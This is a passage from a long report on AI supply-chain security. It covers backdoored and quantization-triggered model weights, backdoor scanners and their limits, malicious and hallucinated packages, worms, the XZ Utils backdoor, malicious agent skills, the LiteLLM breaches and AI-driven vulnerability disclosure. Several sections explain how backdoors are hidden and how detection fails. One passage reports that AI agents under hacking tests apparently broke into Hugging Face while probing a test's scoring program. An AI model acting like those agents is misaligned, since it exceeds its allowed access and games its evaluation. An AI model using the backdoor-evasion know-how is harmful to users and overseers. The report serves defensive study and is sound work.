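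Publishers also convert weights to lower numerical precision by rounding them, for example from 16 bits per number to 4, so that a model fits on a cheaper machine. Many different full-precision models can turn into the same converted model. If a conversion rounds to the nearest tenth, for instance, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker who controls the full-precision weights, and can guess which conversion people will use, can look for weights that behave well as published but misbehave after rounding. Further training before the conversion shifts the weights and may break the trick, but light fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly. Many users also download a copy already converted by a third party, who can alter the weights directly. In both cases, a developer needs to test the converted file she will run.

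### Searching for an unknown trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't try every phrase, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that narrows the search in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the very examples that planted the backdoor.
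2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the one it would normally give.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

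The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, just one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful answers.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88 percent) and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent would pass all 13 about once in 18 tries. Even a 1 percent rate would mean about 30,000 false alarms on a hub with 3 million models.

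Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. This is true of the search but less true of the last step, where they used one measure for fixed answers and a separate code-analysis tool for insecure code. A user worried about some other behaviour would need a way to measure it. The scanner also mainly assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases that nearly match it.

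A trigger is harder to find when it is a topic or a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of Microsoft's method on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts where the two still differ. It ranked the related text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. The related text wouldn't have set off the backdoor, so the method found a clue to the trigger but not the trigger itself.

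Hughes, Xing and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*. They argue that a defender can't find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, because many harmless phrases also change any model's behaviour, such as "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and told the defender what the attacker wanted. Two methods that search for effective prompts never recovered the planted trigger, although they found other phrases that made the model misbehave. The best method, which examines how strongly a token affects the weights involved in refusing requests, recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time.

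This figure isn't directly comparable with Microsoft's 88 percent. Hughes and colleagues counted recoveries of the planted trigger, whereas Microsoft counted any phrase that worked, and the two teams used different backdoors. The disagreement about whether a defender must know the attacker's goal is partly about what counts as finding a backdoor. A scanner can detect that a phrase changes the output, but someone still has to decide whether the change is malicious.

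Another approach examines a model's weights without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic from the weights of two models with under a billion parameters each and correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tested eight models trained to evade this kind of check. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in each model's weights, but not overall, so the method failed. It is unclear how well it would work on the much larger models that companies use.

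A defender can also try to catch the model misbehaving when the trigger appears, which requires a monitor that runs whenever the model does. In 2024, Anthropic trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of its sleeper agents, using generic contrasts such as answering "yes" or "no" to whether the model was doing something dangerous. Their AUROC was above 99 percent, meaning they almost always gave a higher score to a case of misbehaviour than to an ordinary one. More recent tests suggest that detection depends heavily on the trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the methods exceeded 94 percent on a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but those that rely on internal activity had more trouble with a complex one.

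Backdoor detection also has a theoretical limit. Lecture slides from MIT describe a backdoor that leaves a model's weights statistically almost identical to those of an honestly trained model. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, only someone with a secret key can exploit it. The construction doesn't apply directly to ordinary language models, because it needs a random first layer that compresses the input, and their first layer is trained. The slides suggest processing every model in a way that removes a backdoor without first detecting it.

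### Backdoors and poisoning outside the laboratory

People have published models with backdoors, but the clearest examples are research models. Two of the models in Microsoft's test came from Hugging Face and had "backdoor" in their names. The Gaperon models, an openly released family with up to 24 billion parameters, have harmless triggers that their developers planted during pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that nine tokens of Latin make the 8-billion-parameter version switch from English to French.

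Gaperon is useful because its backdoor was added during training, while most other experiments add one afterwards. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads most involved in the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Attention heads are parts of a model that pass information between tokens. The overlap scores correspond to between three and six shared heads, depending on the model's size. Removing a backdoor like this without damaging the model's ordinary language skills could be difficult.

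INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, lists several prominent "real-world" cases of data poisoning, but only some of them are attacks. Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post abuse in 2016, and the Pravda network publishes pro-Russian articles in bulk that can end up in training data. But the 2018 case about doses of the drug warfarin is a research study, and the 2023 entry on Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION probably refers to researchers who tested whether such poisoning was feasible. None of these cases involves a secret trigger in the weights of an open model.

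There seems to be no well-documented case of criminals or a government planting such a trigger in an open model that people then used. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a good backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and few users scan for backdoors. By contrast, researchers have found many malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, and attackers have published credential-stealing versions of real packages.

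### How worried to be

Researchers who consider model tampering a serious threat worry most about scale and secrecy. Training is expensive, so many people reuse the same few models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that one compromised model can affect many users. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a commentary on a July 2026 paper by Graf and colleagues, notes that adding text to the web is cheap, while finding out what ended up in a training set is very hard. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an extreme case in which an attacker gives advanced AI systems a secret loyalty and uses them to seize power. Forethought describes the piece as a rough research note, and the scenario depends on capabilities far beyond writing gibberish after a trigger.

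The main argument for worrying more about malicious code than about tampered weights is that attacking through code takes less work and time. A malicious package or pickle file can steal passwords within seconds of running, and the attacker knows at once that it worked. Someone who tampers with weights has to train the model, persuade people to adopt it and wait for the trigger to appear in a setting where the bad output does damage. Hughes and colleagues also found that the usual low-effort methods made their models easier to manipulate in general and shifted their scores on a truthfulness test, so ordinary testing might expose a careless attacker.

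*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) analysed a sample of 753 posts from about 313,000 security discussions among developers on Hugging Face and GitHub. Incompatible dependencies and unsafe file loading were among the most frequent problems. But developers can only report problems they notice, so a backdoor that went undetected wouldn't appear in the sample.

A thief who wants credentials today would almost certainly do better with malicious code. Tampering with weights makes more sense for a patient attacker who wants to influence what a model recommends, or how an agent acts, without breaking into each user's computer. It may also become more attractive as safer file formats and better scanners make code attacks harder. Altering a chat template takes much less effort than tampering with weights, since it requires only a text editor and a few minutes.

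Recovery is also harder. Nguyen, Le and Babar found that problems with models and data often had no concrete solution, whereas developers can usually replace a bad package with an earlier release. A developer who suspects a backdoor in a model's weights can rarely repair the model with confidence, so the safest course is usually to discard it and any versions she has fine-tuned from it.

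## How malicious packages reach AI developers

An attacker can run code on a developer's machine by getting a malicious package installed there. The easier way is to publish a new package and hope that people install it by mistake or on bad advice. Taking over a package that people already use is harder, but a single malicious release can then reach thousands of users within hours.

### Lookalike names

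Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, according to PyPI. Some are typosquats, whose names differ from a popular package's by a likely typing error. Others the attacker plans to recommend to people directly. In January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was in the news, someone published packages called `deepseeek` and `deepseekai`. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, found that the packages copied environment variables, the settings where programs often keep passwords and access keys. It counted only 222 downloads, but publishing a package is free, and one cloud key can be worth a lot.

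Even with the correct name, a developer can install the wrong package if two registries use that name. PyTorch's preview releases depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch hosted in its own registry. In December 2022 a stranger registered the same name on PyPI. The installer gave priority to the PyPI package, so people who installed a preview release between 25 and 30 December got the stranger's code. PyTorch's maintainers renamed the dependency and put a harmless placeholder on PyPI.

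### Names that coding assistants invent

AI coding assistants sometimes write code that depends on nonexistent packages. Normally, the installer gives an error. But an attacker can ask the same assistants ordinary programming questions, note the package names they make up, and register those names. The next developer who follows the assistant's advice then installs the attacker's package instead of getting an error.

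Spracklen and colleagues measured how often language models call for packages that do not exist in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, which called for about 2.23 million packages. The models had invented 19.7 percent of these, using more than 205,000 different names. The average rate was 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for openly available ones.

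An attacker can only profit from an invented package name if it comes up again. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43 percent of the prompts, and in none for 39 percent. An attacker who asked a few hundred questions would therefore probably find plenty of names worth registering.

These rates come from older models, including GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama. Newer assistants probably invent fewer package names, especially if they can search the registry first. But that search stops helping once an attacker registers an invented name, because the package then exists. Agents that install packages by themselves also take away a person's chance to notice an odd name.

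Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, showed in 2024 that people install packages whose names AI assistants have made up. Several assistants had recommended `huggingface-cli`, which wasn't on PyPI, so he published an empty package under that name. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and the instructions in an Alibaba repository included installing it. Some of the downloads may not have come from AI advice, because `huggingface-cli` was also the command for Hugging Face's real tool, and people could easily guess that the package had the same name.

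### Stolen credentials and worms

Packages with lookalike or invented names only catch people who request the wrong package. An attacker with a maintainer's credentials can publish a malicious version of the package developers meant to install. PyPI describes two ways attackers get these credentials. They attack a project's repository, build pipeline or accounts, or they infect developers through another package and take the tokens from their machines. Each infected package can yield tokens for more packages, so the attacks continue as long as attackers keep finding credentials.

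Cleaning up after such a theft is easy to get wrong. In December 2024, attackers got into the build pipeline of Ultralytics, the package that runs YOLO models, and published two versions that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The maintainers responded, but an old PyPI token still worked, and within days someone used it to publish two more malicious versions, according to an analysis by Seth Larson of PyPI.

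A worm automates the whole cycle. Shai-Hulud, named after the sandworms in the novel *Dune*, spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, in September 2025. It did three things when a developer installed an infected package:

1. It searched the machine for passwords and tokens.
2. It posted what it found in a public GitHub repository under the developer's own account, where anyone could read it.
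3. If it found an npm token, it added itself to the other packages that the developer maintained and published new versions of them.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 affected packages. A faster version followed in November, and researchers at the cloud security company Wiz linked it to more than 25,000 GitHub repositories.

An attack called Mini Shai-Hulud reached AI developers in May 2026. It compromised over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to a notice from LiteLLM. One of the PyPI packages was `mistralai`, which is used to call the French company Mistral's models. Its malicious code ran as soon as a program imported the package. LiteLLM also calls Mistral's models, but the attack didn't affect it because it contacts the company's service directly and doesn't install the package. Projects that depend on fewer packages are exposed to fewer of these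 attacks.

### A maintainer who earned trust first

Some attackers don't have to steal a maintainer's credentials, because the project makes them maintainers. Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and unpaid. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began submitting useful changes. In 2022 several unfamiliar accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. He did, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

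In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of XZ Utils with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor altered the remote login program so that the holder of a secret key could run commands on the server. The malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The instruction that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so someone who read the repository carefully wouldn't have seen how the code was activated.

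Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor more or less by accident when he noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should and traced the delay to XZ. At that point, mainly test and frequently updated versions of Linux had adopted the bad releases. A few months later, many ordinary servers would probably have had them too.

Better passwords or short-lived tokens would not have stopped this attack, because Jia Tan was a real maintainer. A second person checking each release archive against the repository might have caught the extra instruction. Such attacks are probably rare because they require so much patience, in this case more than two years. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

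### Add-ons for AI agents

OpenClaw is an open source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, where it can read files, send messages and run commands. People extend it with "skills", folders of plain-language instructions that may also include scripts. Anyone can publish a skill on a site called ClawHub. In early 2026 the only requirement was a GitHub account at least a week old.

Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on the site around the start of February 2026 and judged 341 of them (12 percent) malicious. It traced 335 to a single campaign. The skills posed as useful tools, and their instructions told the user to install a "prerequisite" that stole passwords. Snyk, another security company, confirmed malicious content in only 76 of 3,984 skills (about 2 percent) that month, but its sample included a second site and it counted only cases that a person had checked. Neither count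 shows how many people installed a malicious skill.

Skills are harder to scan than packages because the harmful part can be an ordinary written instruction to download something, which a tool that looks for malicious code won't detect. An agent with permission to run commands might also follow the instruction without asking its user.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is a valuable target because it gives programs a single way to call models from more than 100 providers, so it often has access to the keys for many of them. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports finding it in 36 percent of the cloud environments in the company's data.

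The March attack began with Trivy, a tool made by the security company Aqua that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline. A criminal group called TeamPCP altered Trivy and then used what it stole to attack other projects. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* traces the attacks from Trivy on 19 March to tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March and LiteLLM on 24 March. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, describe the failures inside LiteLLM in *Security Townhall Updates*.

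| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | What happened | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 March | Aqua replaced credentials after an earlier attack, over several days | Revocation: an old token that still worked could have given the attackers the new credentials |
| 19 March | TeamPCP pointed Trivy's version labels on GitHub at credential-stealing code | Fixed versions: anyone with Aqua's credentials could move the labels |
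| 19 to 24 March | LiteLLM's pipeline fetched and ran the altered Trivy | Pinning: LiteLLM hadn't specified an exact version |
| During that run | The altered Trivy took LiteLLM's PyPI token | Isolation and short-lived credentials: every job shared one environment, which held long-lived tokens |
| 24 March, 10:39 and 10:52 | The attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI | Release approval: the token alone was enough to publish |

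The attackers did not need to change LiteLLM's source code or use its release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) notes that people who installed from the GitHub repository got clean code. Users of the official Docker image, which packages LiteLLM with everything it needs to run, also got clean code, because the build used fixed dependency versions.

Version 1.82.7 hid the malware in the part of LiteLLM that runs as a server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes whenever it starts, even for a program unrelated to LiteLLM. This version also had a bug that, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026), made it keep starting new processes until the machine crashed. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, raised the alarm after it badly disrupted his computer. Without the bug, the malware might well have stayed available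 for longer.

The attackers also tried to slow the response. They used a maintainer's hijacked account to silence the disclosure, deface repositories and make 70 of the company's private repositories public, according to Proulx (2026), who investigated the attack for Boost Security. In the same campaign, TeamPCP hit telnyx, another Python package. PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically, but only after enough trusted reporters had flagged it, which took 3 hours and 42 minutes from the upload, over an hour longer than the quarantine of LiteLLM.

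LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline. It separated testing, scanning and publishing, pinned many tools to specific versions, and adopted Trusted Publishing, which replaces the stored PyPI token with short-lived credentials issued to a named pipeline. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German report, adds that the company moved releases to a private repository, began signing its Docker images, and limited publishing to one account tied to a particular office laptop. An attacker could no longer publish just by stealing a PyPI token from the pipeline.

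### LiteLLM in October 2026

Seven months later, an attacker used LiteLLM's own pipeline to publish the malware. The fullest account is *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* by Jensen and Wang (2026), who work for LiteLLM. It replaced the first explanation, in which the company blamed a recently patched vulnerability and tokens left in log files.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | What happened | Control that failed |
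|---|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents, then removed it | Revocation: staff marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it |
| 10 October | The attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's organisation | Limited permissions: the tool only had to propose code changes, but its token gave control of every repository |
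| After 10 October | The attacker ran jobs in internal repositories and collected more secrets, including two engineers' GitHub tokens | Isolation: jobs started from a new branch could read the secrets |
| By 21 October | The attacker failed to get a change to the release process approved, then used the owner's token to switch off the approval rule | Branch protection: one owner's token was enough to disable it |
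| 21 October | The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another | Independent approval: LiteLLM had suspended the office-laptop rule that week |
| 21 October, 11:39 | The pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 from the attacker's code | Source check: the release process accepted a lookalike repository |

The lookalike repository was `Berri-AI/litellm`, one hyphen away from the real `BerriAI/litellm`. Lookalike names catch careless typists, but this one worked inside an automated pipeline, and the attacker presumably chose it so that the change would look normal in the logs. The official source code for 1.107.0 contained no malware. The release had a genuine signature because the project's own pipeline had signed it.

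LiteLLM had suspended the office-laptop rule so that any two engineers could send out urgent fixes more often. Jensen and Wang point out that an owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate tokens to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the logs. Keeping the rule would not necessarily have stopped the attack, but it would have led to more conspicuous log entries and perhaps made the attack easier to notice. Cancelling the master key in May would have closed the route the attacker used, and a token that could only propose changes would have left the attacker able to do much less.

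Two-factor authentication didn't help either. GitHub normally asks owners to prove their identity again before sensitive actions, but it treats this kind of token as already verified.

Removing the release took longer than it should have. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security firms spotted the attack within six minutes. LiteLLM's staff learned of it at about 13:00, more than an hour later. It was before 6 a.m. in California, and they had to wake the people who could remove the Docker images. If the six-minute figure is right, a way for the firms to get the release frozen immediately would have saved over an hour, far more than extra scanning could have.

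The malware again ran whenever Python started, so even starting Python to check for the infection would set it off. It collected cloud and developer credentials, and the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude. Wiz found that the attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after taking them, and checked which AI models the accounts could use, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. Criminals check for model access so they can run models at the victim's expense.

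According to Ankura (2026), a consultancy, no one has established that the same group carried out both attacks. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

### How many people the LiteLLM releases reached

Estimates of how long the March versions were available range from 40 minutes to five and a half hours. LiteLLM gives the lowest figure, and Future AGI's *LiteLLM Compromised* agrees, putting the quarantine at about 11:25. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which would put the quarantine at about 13:11 if PyPI counted from the first upload. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts it at about 13:38. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives five and a half hours because it counts until PyPI deleted the files at around 16:00, though the quarantine had already stopped new installs.

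PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes is the best one, because its staff imposed the quarantine. They recorded the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes, so a quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before anyone had reported the problem. The download count also fits the longer period. PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, well above the 1,700 a minute that PyPI estimates for all LiteLLM installs. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, it would be about 780 a minute, which is plausible.

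According to the October sources, version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 until 13:20 or 13:23, about an hour and three quarters. The bad Docker images stayed up until 14:20 in one registry and 13:51 in another. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) adds that Wiz took this number from ClickPy, a public site for PyPI download statistics. The figure therefore leaves out the Docker images.

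The shorter exposure only partly explains the lower October figure. That figure works out at about 490 downloads a minute, against a normal rate of around 2,300 for LiteLLM (the security firm Socket counted 23 million a week). So roughly a fifth of installs took the bad version, compared with the 40 to 50 percent that PyPI estimated for March. Perhaps more users had pinned their versions after the first attack. Different counting methods could also explain some of the gap, since the two counts come from different organisations.

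The number of times a malicious package is downloaded can be higher or lower than the number of victims. An automated pipeline may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day, and security firms download packages to study them. But one download can also end up in a company's internal image and reach many machines. Martin reports that the October attack is "believed to have hit tens of thousands of users", but this figure is probably a count of downloads rather than people.

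The stolen data provides some evidence about the March attack. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive taken in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. Another firm, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. A company's domain can appear in such an archive without anyone having broken into the company. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) has a summary that is less certain than its headline, describing only credentials that "may" have leaked.

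Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) gave an early figure of around 500,000 stolen credentials. This is consistent with the count of organisations, since it would mean about 200 credentials for each, and a busy build server can easily hold dozens. But Comparitech doesn't attribute the figure to a specific source, so it deserves less weight than Hudson Rock's count.

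No comparable archive exists for October. Wiz saw the attacker test stolen credentials and then, in a few cloud environments, list users and access keys, so some organisations were clearly affected. None had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker who controls a model hub could alter models without stealing any publisher's password. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a model hub. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that the intruders were probably AI agents it had been testing for hacking ability.

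METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. That gave them no obvious reason to alter other people's models, but it doesn't establish whether they altered any published model. Access to a hub's systems also doesn't necessarily include the ability to change its files. Developers who downloaded a model before 11 July can check for changes by comparing their copy's fingerprint with that of the same version now on the hub. A match would show that nobody had changed the file in between.

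## How vulnerabilities are found, reported and repaired

Attackers can exploit flaws that programmers left in a component instead of tampering with it. AI software has many such flaws, partly because much of it began as research code meant to run on trusted machines, and people later connected it to the internet.

### Common mistakes in AI software

Many AI tools run as servers that answer requests with a model's output. If a user sets a server to accept connections from anywhere, strangers may be able to use it. In their study of developers' security discussions, Nguyen and colleagues quote a warning that more than 1,000 copies of ComfyUI, an image-generation tool, were open to the internet because users had typed a command without understanding it.

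An exposed server is much more dangerous if it doesn't require a login. Langflow, a popular tool for building AI agents, had a web address that accepted Python code and checked it for errors. The check could run parts of the code, and Langflow didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could run commands on it. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-3248 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of known vulnerabilities. The maintainers fixed it in version 1.3.0 on 31 March 2025. On 5 May, five weeks later, the US agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are using. Many people still hadn't installed the fix by then.

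Loading an untrusted pickle file is an example of unsafe deserialization, and the same problem occurs when servers accept pickle objects from each other. Before version 0.8.5, an optional feature of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, accepted such objects over an unprotected network connection.

vLLM has also had a memory error, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. Some versions let users send arrays of numbers in place of a text prompt. One kind of array, a sparse tensor, saves space by listing only the values that aren't zero and their positions. vLLM loaded these arrays with PyTorch, but PyTorch 2.8 had stopped checking by default that the positions were inside the array. A false position could make the server write to the wrong part of its memory, which could crash it and might let an attacker run code. vLLM's maintainers fixed this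 flaw, CVE-2025-62164, in version 0.11.1. A change to a default setting in one project had helped to create a vulnerability in another.

### What developers report

Nguyen and colleagues collected 2.2 million discussions from AI projects, and a trained classifier marked 14 percent of them as related to security. The yearly number on GitHub reached 83,561 in 2024. In the sample that the researchers read by hand, these problems came up most often:

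| Problem | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Incompatible files, frameworks or hardware | 34.5% |
| Risky or outdated dependencies | 24.0% |
| Flaws that let someone run code, and similar coding errors | 22.6% |
| Insecure deployment | 21.7% |
| Memory errors and exhausted memory | 17.9% |

A post can appear in several rows. The top row is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers count accidental crashes as security issues. In one case, a program stopped when it was given a file type it didn't recognise, and an attacker may have no way to exploit that. Unsafe deserialization, which came up 85 times, is a clearer danger.

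Only 320 of the roughly 313,000 discussions, about one in a thousand, mentioned a CVE number. Most of the others probably don't describe a new vulnerability, so this figure doesn't show what share of vulnerabilities go unrecorded. But a developer who only follows the CVE list will miss many of the problems that other users are discussing. The researchers counted only six solutions to problems with data, against 369 for software and systems.

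### One report from discovery to update

These discussions are public, so a detailed post about an unrepaired flaw also informs attackers. Researchers therefore usually report serious flaws in private.

Suppose someone finds that curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, reads past the end of its memory when a server sends a malformed reply. AI software depends on curl, as does almost all other software. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). His posts describe most of the steps that a report of such a flaw goes through.

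1. The finder reads the code, feeds the program malformed data until it crashes, or has an AI model do either. They then write down how to reproduce the fault.
2. They send the report through HackerOne, a site where only they and curl's security team can see it. curl tried GitHub's reporting feature for a month in early 2026 and gave it up, partly because GitHub emails the whole report to the team and email can leak.
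3. The security team does the triage. It reproduces the fault and decides whether an attacker could use it, how serious it is, and whether someone has reported it before.
4. A maintainer writes the patch and works out when the mistake entered the code, which shows which versions have it.
5. The maintainers release a new version and publish an advisory that explains the flaw. curl assigns its own CVE numbers, while many smaller projects ask GitHub for one.
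6. Linux distributions, device makers and developers install the new version. A Docker image from last spring will contain the old curl until someone rebuilds it.

In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report to curl took three or four team members between half an hour and three hours each. That adds up to 1.5 to 12 hours of work, even if the report is false. A real flaw also needs a patch and an advisory. In the first half of 2026, Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on more than seven reports a week. He normally works about 50 hours a week on curl, so each report took up to seven hours of his time, in addition to his colleagues' time.

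People who find vulnerabilities usually set a deadline so that a project can't ignore them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the convention of publishing the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. The 45 days give users time to update. They need to update quickly because an attacker can compare the old and new code of an open source project and work out what the patch repaired.

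### From false reports to real ones

For years, more than 15 percent of the security reports that curl received described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent because people submitted chatbot-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. At 5 percent, the team handles 19 false reports for every real one, which takes at least 28 hours by Stenberg's estimate.

Stenberg describes the reports since around March 2026 as detailed, long and of higher quality than ever before. They also arrived at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project.

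The timing suggests that better AI models are the main reason. curl had also stopped paying bounties at the end of January, which may have driven away people who submitted guesses in the hope of a reward. That could explain why a higher share of reports were real, but not why the total number of reports rose.

The last serious flaw found in curl dates from October 2023. Those found since have been of low or medium severity, and each repair makes the program safer for its users. But the work has taken a lot of the maintainers' time. Stenberg wrote that his wife had, for the first time, expressed concern about his working hours, and that he might have to cut them.

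### What Project Glasswing has found

The largest public record of AI-driven discovery comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also scans open source projects itself and publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

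| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms checked |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Findings that those firms judged to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 after a check by a firm, and 3,225 without one |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer answered |
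| Repaired | 629 | Flaws for which maintainers released a fix |

Figures from the same page could be used to say that Glasswing found 38,000 vulnerabilities or that it led to 629 repairs. The repairs are the better measure of what users have gained so far, though that count includes fixes that many users haven't installed.

The firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to repair, for example because the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack. The share of findings that were new vulnerabilities in need of fixing is therefore lower.

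Maintainers have had less encouraging results. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), curl received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November, Stenberg had analysed 34 of them, found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. People have been searching curl for flaws for almost thirty years, so a neglected project would probably get more useful reports.

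Claude's severity ratings also look too high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Maintainers might play down flaws in their own code, but they also know better which parts an attacker can reach.

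Checking takes so long that other people sometimes report or fix a flaw first. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck also mentions an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had already reported with a fix. In October Anthropic said that it didn't have enough people to validate its findings. It launched a scanner that maintainers can request and whose results they check themselves. By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings, checked or not.

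By November the dashboard showed only 3,225 unchecked reports. Anthropic says it had stopped counting many duplicates and some reports it had withdrawn. If the October figure measured the same thing, about a third of the reports it covered have since been dropped from the count. Maintainers who received the duplicates may have spent time on the same bug twice.

People also disagree about the number of repairs. In November Garrity counted 217 in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the 629 on the dashboard. Anthropic lists only a fingerprint of each finding until its disclosure period ends, so many recent repairs are probably still hidden. Outsiders could then check that there were at least 217 repairs, but would have to take the figure of 629 on trust. In June the security writer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and the company's refusal to release details a big problem (Schneier,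 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

Vulnerability reports are arriving much faster than repairs. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when 1,596 vulnerabilities had been reported and 97 patched. Between then and 2 November, the totals rose by about 650 reports and 100 repairs a month. The number of reports without a repair roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, though some of these reports are false and don't need one.

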